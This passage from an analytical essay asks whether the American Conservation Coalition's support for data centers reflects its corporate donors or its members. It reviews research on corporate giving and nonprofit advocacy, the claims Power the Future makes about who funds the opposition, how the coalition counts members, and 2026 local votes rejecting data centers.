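Economists have found a correlation between corporate donations and nonprofit advocacy. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini, Raymond Fisman and colleagues (2021) matched grants from companies' charitable foundations with comments that the companies and nonprofits sent to federal agencies about proposed rules over more than a decade from 2003. Shortly after a company gave to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments were also closer in wording to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. When recent grantees had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to what the company had written.

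The timing matters because a company and a nonprofit that simply think alike would comment on the same rules before a grant as well as after it. But the result does not show that anybody changed their mind. A small nonprofit may have already agreed with the company but been unable to hire someone to write comments until the grant arrived. The effect on a regulator is much the same either way, because the same source of money is behind what look like two independent opinions.

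*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), an earlier paper by Bertrand, Bombardini, Fisman and Francesco Trebbi, estimated that about 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. For example, company foundations gave more in a congressional district when its representative joined a committee that mattered to the company. The share is presumably higher for gifts to a group that lobbies Congress, because most corporate charity goes to causes such as schools and hospitals.

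In *Corporate Funding and Ideological Polarization about Climate Change*, Yale sociologist Justin Farrell (2016) used software to compare about 40,000 texts that 164 organizations skeptical of climate change had produced between 1993 and 2013. Organizations with corporate funding, including from the ACC donor ExxonMobil, wrote more of the polarizing material and concentrated on different themes from those without it. The ACC doesn't fit this pattern well, because it accepts that people are changing the climate and was still asking the government to cut emissions in 2025.

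These studies are a good reason to take Green's question seriously, but they can't answer it, because an average across many nonprofits doesn't show whether a particular one changed what it said for a donor. Applying Bertrand and colleagues' method to the ACC would require the date of each gift and the donors' own comments on the same subjects. The May 2025 recommendations to Zeldin would be a natural place to start, since the Hamm Institute collected them.

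Advocates for data centers also have reason to value the ACC's reputation. The environmental economist Matthew Burgess told Grist that the ACC was probably "the single most important advocacy group" behind Republicans' shift on climate change. A conservation group with that reputation can defend a data center more credibly than Amazon can. But a donor who visibly dictated the group's positions would weaken that reputation, so a group that already agrees is more attractive to fund.

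### Do wealthy donors pay for the opposition?

Power the Future, a group that campaigns for energy development, makes the same kind of argument as Green, but about opponents of data centers. Its *Manufactured Outrage* (2026) argues that rich donors finance a national campaign against data centers and disguise it as local protest. The group asked two congressional committee chairs to investigate, according to Fox News.

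Its money trail consists of three grants:

| From | To | Amount | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyss Foundation | New Venture Fund | $9.5 million | 2019 |
| New Venture Fund | Sierra Club Foundation | $100,000 | 2023 |
| Sixteen Thirty Fund | Sierra Club | $3.84 million | 2024 |

Hansjörg Wyss is a Swiss billionaire, and the other two funds pass donors' money on to progressive causes. Fox News adds the grants up to more than $13 million and says it is unclear whether anyone gave the money to oppose data centers. The largest grant seems very unlikely to have had that purpose, because Wyss's foundation made it in 2019, about six years before Food & Water Watch became, by its own account, the first national organization to demand a moratorium. The New Venture Fund had 823 American grant recipients in 2023. Less than $4 million of the money Fox News counted went to the Sierra Club and its foundation,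 which work on many other issues.

Power the Future has better evidence that national groups help organize the opposition. A Food & Water Watch organizer told *Wired* that New York's moratorium bill was "our idea". The head of MediaJustice, which campaigns on technology and race, described a working group in which national organizations share information about data center fights. In Wisconsin, the Sierra Club and three other groups published a 34-page toolkit that teaches residents to track permits and pitch stories to newspapers. Power the Future also treats phrases such as "millions of gallons" in campaign materials from different states as signs of a common script, though people worried about a data center's water use would probably use that phrase without one.

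Donors and members can also be considered as explanations for the critics' positions, with results similar to those for the ACC. Food & Water Watch and the Sierra Club fought pipelines and fracking long before the AI boom, so their objections did not originate with recent donors. Their largest funders can be as hard to identify as the ACC's. Food & Water Watch's biggest gift in 2023 was $6.1 million from the Columbus Foundation in Ohio, which manages about 1,500 donors' accounts. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the ACC's largest known funder, works in much the same way, so outsiders can't tell who was behind either foundation's gift.

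Environmental groups also have an interest in the fight over data centers. It has given them a new rallying cause and fundraising pitch, according to *‘A better way to be relevant’* (Colman, 2026). Axios reports in *Democrats see pollution as next data center battle line* (2026) that Climate Power, which the Sierra Club founded with two other liberal organizations, advises candidates to talk about data centers' pollution.

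The industry spends far more money openly than it does through the ACC. In August 2026, Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to the pro-AI super PAC Leading the Future, was starting a campaign for data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin and had about $50 million on hand, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). That sum is more than 160 times the $300,000 that the ACC and ACC Action spent on lobbying.

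Power the Future concedes that the residents at town halls "are real" and that their worries about water and power bills are legitimate. A toolkit from Washington can make a protest better organized, but 900 people would not have come to a county meeting in Monroe County, Georgia, unless they already disliked the project.

### What counts as a member

The ACC had about 5,000 members in 2021. It reported 60,000 at the end of 2024 and told Zeldin in May 2025 that it had "75,000 young leaders". By the end of that year it had 100,000 members, according to its *ACC Reaches 100,000 Grassroots Members in 2025* (2026). Green's figure for November 2026 is roughly 150,000, thirty times the 2021 total.

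Being a member of the American Conservation Coalition or ACC Action is more like subscribing to a mailing list than paying dues. The Coalition calls signing up "quick and free" and asks for a name and address. On an older version of the sign-up page, it told people to "do as little or as much as you want", with no set time commitment (American Conservation Coalition). People who give their details on ACC Action's website agree to become members of that organization.

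The ACC's events also suggest that most members are not very active. It gained about 40,000 members in 2025 and held nearly 500 events, or about 80 new members per event. Most of the events described in its 2024 annual report were smaller than that: 15 people toured a nuclear plant, 17 cleaned up around Wrigley Field, 25 visited a vineyard and 35 collected trash in Houston. Many of the new members probably joined online or at a booth. The ACC had 84 "community ambassadors" recruiting in 2025, and it had paid the 54 it used in 2024.

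The 150,000 figure could still be accurate, and many advocacy groups count their supporters just as loosely. The ACC has called 100,000 "ultimately an arbitrary number" (American Conservation Coalition). But the fact that people once filled in a form is little evidence of what they think of data centers, and the ACC does not claim in its membership announcement that its members support data centers.

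The ACC does not really present itself as following its members, either. "We shaped culture and policy followed," it wrote in the same post about reaching 100,000. Its founders set out to change Republicans' minds about the environment when most disagreed with them. In a February 2020 Pew Research Center poll cited by Inside Climate News, about one in five Republicans thought climate change should be a top priority for the president and Congress, compared with four in five Democrats. A group like that expects to hold views its own side doesn't yet share, so it may not worry much if conservatives disagree with it about data centers.

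Members seem to share the group's enthusiasm for nuclear power. In 2024, Texas members organized a series of panels on it, and North Carolina members held three screenings of a pro-nuclear film. There is no comparable record of chapters campaigning for data centers before the national leadership took up the subject.

### What Republican voters have done

Many conservative voters have turned against data centers near their homes. *A grassroots NIMBY revolt is turning voters in Republican strongholds* (Roytburg, 2025) described this opposition as early as December 2025. Republicans made up 55% of the elected officials who had publicly opposed data center projects, according to a Data Center Watch count that Power the Future cites. In South Carolina, 20 Republicans and one Democrat sponsored a moratorium bill. Voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every town council member who had supported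 a data center for Amazon, one of the ACC's donors.

Climate Power wrote in an August 2026 memo that public opinion on data centers "is cratering", according to Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026). The memo gave Democrats campaign advice, so it is not a neutral source. Even a neutral poll could mislead if it asked only about data centers in general, because people may accept that the country needs them and still not want one near their homes.

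Votes on actual proposals are better evidence. In June 2026, left-leaning Monterey Park, California, permanently banned data centers, Spotlight PA (2026) reported. On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

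These places aren't representative of the country, because towns usually vote on data centers only when residents are already fighting over them. The totals also don't separate Republicans from Democrats, or younger conservatives from older ones. Still, a near-sweep in 10 states is hard to explain by liberal voters alone.

Someone can want faster federal permits for pipelines and power lines and still vote to keep a data center out of town, so the votes don't show that conservatives opposed BAAJA. The ACC's localism principle would allow both positions. But the results make it harder for the ACC to claim it speaks for rural conservatives when it promotes data centers. Its "farmland-friendly" plan came out two months before the election and may have been partly an attempt to win these voters back.
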